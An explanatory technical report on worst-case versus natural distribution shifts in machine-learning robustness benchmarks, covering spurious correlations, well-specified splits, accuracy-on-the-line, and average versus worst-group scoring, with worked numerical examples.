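# Worst-case and natural distribution shifts in robustness benchmarks, and how to choose between them

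## What worst-case and natural shifts are

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how a machine-learning model performs on data that differ from its training data. Models are usually tested on held-out examples from the same source as the training examples, which does not reveal faults that appear only when the source changes. Some robustness benchmarks deliberately break a misleading pattern in the training data to test whether a model depends on it. Others use differences that occur in ordinary use, between hospitals, cameras, users or years, to test how well a model performs in a new setting.

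To test a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that names the animal in a photograph, a tester can cut out each animal and paste it onto a different background. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) did this with photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, grouped into nine broad classes, seven of them kinds of animal. A common image model, ResNet-50, named the right class for 89.9% of the pasted pictures when the new background came from another photograph of the same class, and for 75.6% when it came from a class picked at random. Both sets used the same objects and had the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the gap of about 14 percentage points comes from the backgrounds.

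A tester can also use unaltered photographs taken by different cameras. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera traps, which are motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They tested it on pictures taken on other days at those ten sites and on pictures from nine new sites. All the sites were in the American Southwest and had the same species. The classifier got 19% of pictures wrong at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones.

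The background swap tests whether the classifier uses the scenery to decide what the animal is. It predicts error rates in the field poorly, because animals there do not appear against random backgrounds. The camera test estimates how much accuracy a biologist should expect to lose when installing a new camera, but it does not identify the cause. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error still rose at new cameras, from 8% to nearly 20%, so the scenery outside the box cannot be the whole explanation. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts of this sort, list what else varies from camera to camera: lighting, colour, angle, vegetation and how common each animal is.

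### The basic terms

A distribution describes which inputs and labels occur, and how often. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution behind a model's training data and the one behind the data it meets in testing or use. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one camera. Koh and colleagues write the training distribution as a weighted mixture of domains,

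$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d,$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution of domain $d$ and $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is its share of the training data. The test distribution gives the domains different shares. In domain generalization, every test domain had a share of zero in training, as with a new camera. In subpopulation shift, every test domain was present in training but in a different proportion, as when a model learns from many satellite images of the Americas and few of Africa and then has to do well on both.

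Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and fresh pictures from the ten familiar cameras are close to in-distribution. Data from a different distribution, such as pictures from the nine new cameras, are out-of-distribution (OOD).

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the standard way to train a model. It looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average error on the $n$ training examples,

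$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i)),$$

where $L$ is the penalty for answering $f(x_i)$ when the true label is $y_i$. For the animal classifier this means as few mistakes as possible over all the training photographs taken together. Nothing in the formula favours the outline of an animal over the grass it stands on.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the example of a training set in which most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. Grass then predicts "cow" well, so using it lowers the training loss that ERM minimizes. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but can weaken, vanish or reverse elsewhere. The animal's shape is a stable feature because its link to the label stays the same across the domains considered. Beery and colleagues ran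 a commercial image-labelling service on photographs of cows. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for one picture taken on a beach included water and seashore, and not cow.

Whether a feature is stable depends on which domains are considered. Coat colour might be stable across cameras with a white flash, but not once infrared cameras are included.

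A shift can alter how often some attribute occurs, or it can alter which label goes with that attribute. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, separate the two with coloured shapes. The model has to name the shape, $y$, and colour is a nuisance attribute, $a$. The frequency of each shape is

$$p(y) = \sum_a p(y \mid a)\, p(a).$$

$p(a)$ changes if red shapes are rare or absent in training but common in the test. $p(y \mid a)$ changes if most hearts are red in training but hearts come in every colour in the test, and a model that learned "red means heart" will then fail. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses a related pair of terms from an earlier benchmark: diversity shift, where inputs come from a region that training never covered, and correlation shift, where spurious correlations change or reverse. A new camera can bring both, because it has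 its own lighting and view, and in the data of Beery and colleagues each site also had its own mix of species.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is dependable enough to help predict the tide.

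Machine-learning researchers seldom use "spurious" that way. Bell and Wang sorted 287 papers by the reasons given for calling a correlation spurious, and a paper could fall into more than one category.

| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalize to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
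| A human would not use it for the task | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

These reasons often agree. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that picked up on a metal token that technicians place on the patient before an X-ray, and whose position differed slightly between hospitals. The token has nothing to do with lungs, no doctor would diagnose from it, the cue fails at another hospital, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt someone. In other cases the reasons conflict. Online comments that mention minority groups do contain more abuse, and that correlation is stable enough to generalize, but a filter that uses it will harm people by punishing innocent mentions of those groups.

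The generalization sense is the most useful for benchmarks because it can be checked with test data. Bell and Wang object that papers using this sense rarely say which distributions a correlation has to generalize to, and that no correlation would hold in every conceivable one. This is a fair objection, and naming the domains addresses it. In the rest of this report, a spurious correlation is one that holds in the training data but can weaken, vanish or reverse in the other domains under consideration, regardless of what caused it or whether anyone finds it objectionable.

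*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines spurious correlations more narrowly, as relationships that improve ID performance and harm OOD performance. For example, grass might predict cows a little less well in a new country but still help a classifier there. That correlation is spurious in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, at least for that country.

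### Where the shift comes from, and how the score is taken

"Worst-case shift" and "worst-group accuracy" belong to two separate decisions in designing a benchmark, though people often treat them as the same idea. One decision is whether to construct the shift or find it in data that someone collected for another purpose. The other is how to score the model's answers. Average accuracy counts every test example equally, while worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group of test examples the model does worst on. Benchmarks exist for all four combinations of constructed or found shift with average or worst-group scoring.

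| | Average score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| **Constructed shift** | ImageNet-9: objects on swapped backgrounds | Waterbirds: birds on land or water backgrounds |
| **Found shift** | Camelyon17-wilds: tumour detection at a hospital absent from training | FMoW-wilds: land use in later satellite images, scored on the worst world region |

A model's score can depend heavily on whether it is measured by average or worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds dataset consists of cut-out birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, and the background matches the bird in about 95% of the training images (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the exact counts for the four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A model that classified these 4,795 images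 by background alone would get 240 wrong, including every image in the two mismatched groups, so its average accuracy would be 95% and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Data that was not designed to mislead a model can show a similar but smaller gap in accuracy between groups. On FMoW-wilds, Koh and colleagues report 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, and the lower number is the benchmark's score. Nobody designed the data so that a cue would mislead the model about Africa. The benchmark uses the worst-group score because good results are wanted in every region, and that score does not by itself show what the model relies on.

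A distribution shift can be both worst-case and natural. It is worst-case if it removes or inverts a spurious correlation, so that a model relying on that correlation fails, and natural if it arises in real data collection or use. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to spot collapsed lungs by the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosis. Using such a model on patients who have not yet been treated would be a natural shift that removes this cue. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for real events that cause such shifts, for example a pandemic, as sources of test data. Most well-known worst-case tests are constructed, however, because this lets their makers choose which correlation to break.

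The term "natural" can also be misleading. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if someone has altered them. ImageNet-A is natural by that definition, because it consists of real photographs, selected from a large downloaded set because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. But that selection created the shift, so this report does not count it as natural. Because the images were selected to be hard, the error rate on them does not estimate the error rate on photographs in general.

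### Removal, inversion and adversarial examples

A tester can break the correlation between a cue and the label by removing it or inverting it. Removing the correlation makes the cue uninformative. For example, each background becomes as likely to appear behind one animal as behind another. Inverting the correlation makes the cue point to the wrong answer. Suppose a model for a two-class task uses only a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training. The model scores 90% on data like its training data, 50% (the same as guessing) when the correlation is removed, and 10% when it is inverted so that the cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

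Xiao and colleagues built both versions. One set uses random backgrounds, which removes the correlation. In the other, every object of a class stands on a background from the next class in a fixed order, so the background is consistently misleading. The ResNet-50 that scored 89.9% with matching backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones scored 71.2% on this set. Most of the drop came from losing a helpful cue, and the misleading cue added about four points. They also trained a model on random backgrounds. It scored between 71% and 72% on all three sets, which suggests that the sets are about equally hard for a model that doesn't rely on backgrounds. But this model reached only 73% on ordinary photographs, against 86% for one trained on the same number of unaltered images.

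Whether a test set inverts a correlation depends on the model's training data. A model that Xiao and colleagues trained on consistently wrong backgrounds scored 78% on test pictures of the same kind but only 48% when the backgrounds matched the objects, so the match that helps other models misled this one.

Benchmarks still use both designs, removing a training correlation from the test data or inverting it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) tests removal one picture at a time, using pairs from ImageNet-9 that show the same object at the same place and size, one on a background of its own class and one on a random background. Wiles and colleagues remove correlations by making every combination of attributes equally common in their test data. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses, colour goes with the label in the training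 domains and against it in the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) gives this inversion as an example of a catastrophic failure for models that rely on colour.

Adversarial examples are another kind of worst case. Each is a single input with a tiny change computed to make a particular model fail. In one setting, Taori and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. Within that limit, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction raises the model's error. The change need not involve any cue that a person could name, and fooling a different model may take a different change. Removal and inversion instead alter the relation between a known cue and the label across a whole test set, and the same test set can be used for every model.

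Xiao and colleagues also ran an experiment that falls between worst-case and natural shifts. For each object, they searched for a background that would make the model name the background's class, and they found one for 87.5% of objects. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, the change is large and visible, but the search also looks for the worst case for one model, object by object. The 87.5% is therefore not an error rate for random backgrounds, let alone for photographs from a new camera.

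## Theory: when a test exposes reliance on a spurious correlation

A model can rely heavily on a spurious correlation and still do well on out-of-distribution data. This reliance lowers its ranking only if the correlation weakens so much in the test data that the model would have done better without it. How much the correlation must weaken depends on which other features the model could have used.

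### An example with two cues

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels in blurry photographs, and the two animals are equally common. The animal's outline indicates the right class 75% of the time in every domain, so it is a stable cue. The background indicates the right class 85% of the time in the training data, but this figure varies between domains. Within each class, errors in the two cues are independent.

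When the cues agree, the best answer is the one they both indicate. When they disagree, the background is right about 65% of the time, because the background alone is right in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of photographs and the outline alone is right in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. The most accurate model for the training data therefore always follows the background. It scores 85% on fresh data from the training distribution, against 75% for a model that uses only the outline, so ERM will favour the background given enough data.

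On the test data, each model is exactly as accurate as its cue.

| Reliability of the background in the test data | Background model | Outline model | Effect of relying on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (no shift) | 85% | 75% | gains 10 points |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | gains 5 points |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | none |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | loses 25 points |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | loses 65 points |

At 80%, the shift lowers the background model's score by five points. A developer who compared the two models on this test would still choose the background model, and that would be the right choice for this domain. But the developer could not tell from the comparison that the same model scores 10% in a domain where most cows stand on sand.

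The model that relies on the background becomes less accurate than the outline model once the background is right less than 75% of the time, because the outline is right 75% of the time. This happens well before the correlation disappears. When the background is right 60% of the time, it is still better than chance, but the model that relies on it is 15 points less accurate than the outline model. If the outline were right only 60% of the time, the background model would not fall behind until the background was right less than 60% of the time.

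### Well-specified and misspecified tests

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes this comparison into a general definition. Let $f_{\text{train}}$ be the most accurate model for the training distribution, free to use every feature, and let $f_{\text{stable}}$ be the most accurate model that uses only stable features. A split into training and test data is well specified if

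$$\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{train}}) < \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{stable}}),$$

and misspecified otherwise. On the training distribution $f_{\text{train}}$ is at least as accurate as $f_{\text{stable}}$, because it has more features to choose from. In the example, the split is well specified whenever the background's reliability is below 75%.

The test is "misspecified" only for detecting reliance on spurious correlations. The 80% test still gives a good estimate of the background model's accuracy in that domain.

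The comparison requires dividing the features into stable and spurious ones. The spurious features must improve accuracy in training, since otherwise using them would not make a model more accurate. The stable features must also stay stable in the test data. If the outlines were harder to read there, both models could lose accuracy, or the outline model could lose more, and the result would no longer isolate the effect of the background.

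How far does a correlation have to move? Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, give a condition in words: the non-causal correlations reverse out of distribution, or their signal-to-noise ratio falls sufficiently. An example with measured quantities in place of yes-or-no cues shows what "sufficiently" can mean. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the model see a stable feature $s$ and a spurious feature $u$:

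$$s = y + \text{noise}, \qquad u = m\,y + \text{noise}.$$

In training, $m = 1$ and both noises are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The two features are then equally informative, so the most accurate model adds them and answers with the sign of the sum. It is right 92% of the time, and a model that uses $s$ alone is right 84% of the time. In the test data the strength $m$ can change, and so can the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise in $u$. The accuracy of the model that adds the features becomes

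$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+m}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The model that uses $s$ alone stays at $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. The split is therefore well specified when $1 + m < \sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$.

Any reversal ($m < 0$) satisfies this inequality. If the noise is unchanged, weakening $m$ to below about 0.41 also satisfies it. If $m$ is unchanged, the noise in $u$ has to grow by more than 73% to satisfy it. A drop in $m$ from 1 to 0.6 would be a large change by most standards, but the split would still be misspecified.

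The stable-only model is a reference point and need not be the best possible model for the test data. At $m = 0.41$, the model that adds the features and the model that ignores $u$ both score 84%, but a model that gives $u$ a weight of 0.41 scores 86%. The weakened feature is still somewhat useful, but the trained model relies on it too much because it keeps the weight it learned in training.

The definition could explain why plain ERM often achieves the best OOD accuracy on popular benchmarks, since this is the expected result if those benchmarks are misspecified. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) points to another explanation, which is that a single classifier does well in every domain on many of the vision tasks used in this literature. ERM could then succeed because the stable features are good enough on their own. Such a split is also misspecified, since $f_{\text{train}}$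 loses nothing by its choice of features. But OOD accuracy on a misspecified split cannot distinguish a model that recognizes the animal from one that relies on grass that happens to predict the label in the test domain, and the first is much safer to use elsewhere.

For the same reason, Salaudeen's remark in Stanford HAI's article that benchmarks with accuracy on the line contain no spurious correlations that models should ignore needs qualifying. It holds for the score on the benchmark itself, which improves when a model uses the correlation. But the 80% test still contains the background correlation, and a developer who plans to use the model in other domains may have good reason to want a model that ignores it.

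### The theorem about accuracy on the line

Most benchmarks don't come with a known list of stable features, so we can't compute $f_{\text{stable}}$ for them directly. It is much easier to observe how ID and OOD accuracy vary across many models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models with higher ID accuracy tended to have higher OOD accuracy, with a strong correlation on several image benchmarks. The correlation held across architectures, training-set sizes and training durations.

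The two-cue example shows why this pattern bears on the definition. Take a series of models that go by the background on a share $\lambda$ of the photographs, chosen at random, and by the outline on the rest. If the background's reliability in the test data is $q$ percent, their accuracies in percent are

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = 75 + 10\lambda, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = 75 + (q-75)\lambda.$$

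Plotted against each other, these accuracies form a straight line with slope $(q-75)/10$, which is +0.5 at $q = 80$ and −2.5 at $q = 50$. The slope changes sign at $q = 75$, where the split becomes well specified. So for this series of models, a rising line means that the test cannot show the harm of using the background.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* proves a general theorem that supports the same conclusion. It shows that the shifts that are well specified and also have perfect accuracy on the line form a set of measure zero. Measure generalizes length, area and volume, and a single point on a ruler, for example, has zero length. Such shifts may exist, but the probability of picking one at random from a continuous range of shifts is zero.

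"Perfect" has a precise meaning here. Salaudeen and colleagues, in their work on aggregation, take over a definition from Miller and colleagues. Accuracy on the line holds with tolerance $\epsilon$ if there is a number $a$ such that

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every model } f.$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of $\Phi$, rescales accuracy so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This spreads out the scores near 100%, where a gain of one point means more. The line rises if $a$ is positive, and the fit is exact if $\epsilon$ is zero.

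In the example with measured features, suppose the noise stays the same and only $m$ changes. A model that gives $s$ the weight $v$ and $u$ the weight $w$ has rescaled accuracies of

$$\frac{v+w}{\sqrt{v^2+w^2}} \;\text{(ID)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{v+mw}{\sqrt{v^2+w^2}} \;\text{(OOD)}.$$

These are proportional for every choice of weights, and so give a perfect line, only if $m = 1$. That point has no shift and is not well specified.

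This calculation also shows a weakness of the theorem as a practical guide. A perfect line across all models is such a strict requirement that misspecified shifts also fail it, including the split at $m = 0.8$. In practice, researchers see a correlation of 0.8 or 0.95 among the models they happened to train, and we cannot tell from the theorem alone how often a well-specified shift produces a correlation that high.

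### Which shifts, and which models

Whether a set of shifts has measure zero depends on the collection of possible shifts it is compared with, and someone has to choose that collection. Hospitals and cameras produce particular kinds of change rather than drawing at random from everything mathematically possible. These changes could be concentrated in a region that seems negligible within the chosen collection, just as trains are always on railway tracks even though the tracks cover almost none of a country's area.

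The choice of distribution over shifts matters even more for approximate lines, where the result depends on the share of shifts on each side of a threshold. In the two-cue example, three quarters of the shifts are well specified if every reliability from 0 to 100% is equally likely in the test data, but only one third are if the reliability ranges from 70% to 85%. Nobody knows the right distribution for real shifts, so the theorem does not give the probability that a given benchmark is misspecified.

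The definition of the line also requires it to hold for every model, but a study can only plot the models it has. Suppose the background matches the correct label 60% of the time in the test data. The split is well specified, because the outline model would score 75%. Now suppose that every model in the study uses the background, and that they differ only in how often they fail to read it and guess instead. A model that reads the background on a share $t$ of photographs scores $50 + 35t$ percent in distribution and $50 + 10t$ percent out of distribution. All these models lie on a straight, rising line in raw accuracy. If the study had a hundred of them, spread evenly from almost pure guessing to perfect reading, the correlation would still be 0.86 after adding the outline model to the plot.

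Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the observed relationship between ID and OOD accuracy depends on which models are compared on real data too. They took ten networks that the makers of Camelyon17-wilds, the tumour-detection benchmark, had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among models built on the same network, OOD accuracy usually fell as ID accuracy rose with longer training. This pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models trained for ten passes. Those models formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy, as an earlier large study had reported for this dataset.

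They then added a penalty that pushed the retrained layers to use different features. The resulting models covered a wider range, across which OOD accuracy rose and then fell. The example with measured features shows the same pattern at $m = 0.41$. A little weight on the spurious feature helps on the test data, but the full training weight removes that gain.

Teney and colleagues list five patterns that a plot of many models can show.

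| Pattern | Proposed cause |
|---|---|
| OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy | The shift is mild |
| Similar ID accuracy, widely varying OOD accuracy | Several features fit the training data equally well, and some are less reliable elsewhere |
| OOD accuracy is low for every model | The shift is so severe that nothing learned in training carries over |
| No clear trend | Several features fit, and training often stops at a poor solution |
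| OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises | The features that are best for the training data are wrong for the test data |

Only the falling pattern corresponds directly to the inequality between $f_{\text{train}}$ and $f_{\text{stable}}$. Teney and colleagues call the cause of this pattern "misspecification" because the training objective conflicts with the goal of OOD accuracy, but in benchmark terminology, a split with that conflict is called "well-specified".

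Whether a split exposes reliance on a spurious correlation also depends on the models' training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* reports that adding a training domain with the reversed colour correlation to Colored MNIST brings worst-case accuracy much closer to typical accuracy. For large models with unknown training data, there may be no clear answer. Salaudeen and colleagues selected subsets of several OOD test sets on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. They then tested vision-language models, which can classify images from a written description without training on the dataset. These models' accuracy on the same subsets correlated strongly and positively with their accuracy on the "in-distribution" data, and the lowest correlation for each dataset ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues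 warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the models may have trained on both sets of images or on neither, and in either case the comparison doesn't test the shift that the benchmark's makers intended.

### A strong line can hide a reversal

A test set can be misspecified as a whole but contain a well-specified part. Suppose the background predicts the correct label 85% of the time in nine tenths of the test photographs, as in training, and 10% of the time in the remaining tenth. Overall, it is right 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 10% = 77.5% of the time. The background model beats the outline model on the full test set but fails almost completely on that tenth. The parts that Salaudeen and colleagues selected show that averages can hide this kind of failure in real benchmarks.

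They also mention a rival view, that a correlation which holds in the aggregate is not spurious. This view is reasonable for someone who needs the highest average accuracy on exactly that mix of photographs, because using the background raises that average. It is much less reasonable if the tenth consists of one hospital's patients or one region's users, or if the mix may change. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of the association between occupation and gender, which is so widespread that it may be present in both training and test data. A model that uses this association will look accurate on average but do worse for the people who don't fit it.

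### A missing line can have other causes

Under the theorem, a perfect line is evidence against a split being well specified, but a weak or falling line does not establish that a split is well specified, because factors other than spurious correlations can also break the pattern.

Label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, is another. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used satellite images in which world region was spuriously correlated with the label, and corrupted some of the training labels with a noise probability of 0.5. They fine-tuned more than 400 models and tested them on the original WILDS test set. Among models that had completely memorized the noisy training set, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. When the training labels were clean, higher ID accuracy went with higher OOD accuracy, even though the spurious correlation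 was still there. The relationship was also positive, but weaker, for models that trained on the noisy labels and stopped before memorizing them.

The last comparison is the most informative because the training data, spurious correlation and test set stayed the same, yet the line changed from falling to rising when the models were trained differently. The direction of the line therefore doesn't depend on the shift alone. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that spurious correlation without label noise was not enough to reverse the line in these datasets, and they present evidence that label noise without spurious correlation was not enough either.

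The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear model. The features that genuinely determine the label cannot reproduce a wrong label, so a model that has to fit it must put weight on nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. More wrong labels require more such weight. This does little harm on data like the training data, but it makes the model sensitive to any shift in the nuisance features. Suppose that a classifier uses $k$ nuisance features with weights of size between $\tau$ and $M$, that $\gamma$ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, that $\sigma$ is the spread of the shift, and that $C$ is the largest score of any example in the positive class. If $C \le \tau\gamma k$, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the shift flips the answer on a positively classified example with a probability of at least

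$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

With other quantities fixed, this approaches certainty as the number of nuisance features grows. In simulations with one useful feature among 300, larger training sets improved ID accuracy with or without label noise. With noise, they reduced OOD accuracy because they contained more wrong labels to memorize.

In this linear setting, a model that uses only the useful features makes no errors on clean data, so no model can be more accurate in training. A shift in the nuisance features cannot make the split well specified under the definition, but the line can still fall.

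Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on some artificial image corruptions and on Camelyon17-wilds. They offer a possible explanation based on normally distributed data, in which changes in covariance, the way features vary together, affect the correlation.

Difficult or mislabelled test images can also remove the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy, though they seem less likely to reverse it. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the OOD examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation between the two accuracies was near zero and rarely negative. A clearly negative relationship is therefore better evidence of a harmful spurious correlation than the absence of a relationship, provided that someone has checked for memorized label noise.

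### Why training picks up spurious features even when stable ones suffice

In the two-cue example, the background was useful to the model because the outline matched the label only 75% of the time. If the outline had matched it 95% of the time, the most accurate model would have used only the outline, and no change in the background could have reduced its accuracy. Yet trained models rely on backgrounds even in many image tasks where the object's shape fully determines the label.

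In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study why models rely on spurious features even in tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the stable features predict the label perfectly and have the same distribution in every domain. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the stable features within each class.

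The simplest such task has four kinds of example: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass. They sit at the corners of a rectangle, with the animal on the horizontal axis and the background on the vertical one. A max-margin classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. Here that is a vertical line between cows and camels, which ignores the background no matter how rare cows on sand are. The example must therefore leave out some property of real data that leads classifiers to rely on the background.

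Real examples vary in difficulty, which can lead a classifier to rely on a spurious feature such as the background. On MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger training set. They suspect this is because larger sets contain more rare and hard examples. When most training examples have the usual background for their class, separating the few exceptions by their stable features takes much smaller weights than separating the whole set that way. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. Because the max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that separate the whole set, it uses the background for the majority and the stable features mainly for the exceptions.

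They also bound its effect. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole set, with the spurious feature taking the values +1 and −1. Its weight in the max-margin classifier then satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the background changes an example's score by twice the weight, or at least 1.2, enough to misclassify examples that the classifier had classified with the minimum margin of 1. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

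The training procedure also contributes to this reliance. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, and at the start every example influences the step about equally. If the background agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the examples, the first step increases the background's weight in proportion to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is 0.7 when $p = 0.85$ and zero when $p = 0.5$. The steps shrink as the model improves, so this early reliance on the background takes extremely long to undo. Without geometric skew, the influence of the spurious feature relative to the stable ones declines in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand units to a million. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew.

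One experiment separated statistical skew from geometric skew by starting with two copies of a set of images. An added feature agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, so the two together contained no correlation between feature and label. The agreeing copy was then duplicated until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so this changed the frequencies but not the geometry. Neural networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the added feature, both on digits with an extra channel switched on or off and on CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line.

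These results complicate the definition of a well-specified split. If the stable features predict the label perfectly, the most accurate model in principle uses them alone, so $f_{\text{train}}$ and $f_{\text{stable}}$ are equally accurate everywhere and every split is misspecified. But the model that training actually produces does use the background, and a test that reverses the background will expose that reliance. For practical purposes, the definition should compare this trained model with the best stable-only model.

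The proofs behind the skew explanation cover only linear models on easy tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues stress that other kinds of failure arise in more complicated settings. In one of their experiments, most pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a minority had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. Giving all the test pictures a green tint still lowered a neural network's accuracy by at least 20 points. They trace this to a hidden correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which no person would notice by looking. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset without any spurious correlation they could conceive of between interpretable factors, and classifiers still did worse out of distribution than in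 distribution. The drop in accuracy alone cannot show whether hidden correlations remained or something else makes unfamiliar data harder.

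## Theory: which decisions average and worst-case scores support

A developer may use a robustness benchmark to audit a model or to forecast its accuracy at the next site where it is deployed. An audit tests whether the model depends on something it should not, such as the background behind an animal. Audits and forecasts can favour different models, so the developer needs to know which one the decision calls for.

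### Expected error and maximum error

Let $R_d(f)$ be the error rate of model $f$ in domain $d$. For a forecast, the developer treats the next domain as a random draw from a population $Q$ of domains and estimates the expected error,

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim Q}\left[R_d(f)\right].$$

For an audit, the developer chooses a set $\mathcal{D}$ of domains that could occur and looks for the largest error,

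$$R_{\max}(f) = \max_{d\in\mathcal{D}} R_d(f).$$

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) explains that research on domain generalization commonly uses one of these two formulas as its goal. The average requires a weight for every domain, while the maximum requires only the set of domains. The maximum therefore counts a rare domain as much as a common one.

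The maximum works as an audit only if the set contains a domain where a model does better by ignoring the suspect cue. A low maximum is then good evidence that the model doesn't rely heavily on the cue. A high maximum is harder to interpret, because something other than the cue, such as a blurry camera, could also cause it. To find the cause, the tester needs domains that differ only in the cue, like the photographs with swapped backgrounds.

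### An example with ten hospitals

Suppose a developer has tested two diagnostic models at ten hospitals with equal numbers of patients.

| | Nine hospitals | Tenth hospital | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 85% | 40% |
| Model B | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Model A's average accuracy is one point higher than model B's, but its worst-case accuracy is 44 points lower. If a share $p$ of all hospitals resemble the tenth, A's average accuracy in percent is $90 - 50p$, while B's stays at 84. B therefore has the higher average when $p$ is above 12%.

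The forecast therefore depends on $p$, and ten hospitals give a poor estimate of it. Even if they are a random sample from a large population, finding one bad hospital in ten gives a 95% confidence interval for the true share of about 0.3% to 45%, so we cannot tell from these data which model is better on average. The average also depends on how the hospitals are weighted. If the tenth hospital treats a fifth of all patients, A's accuracy per patient is only 80%.

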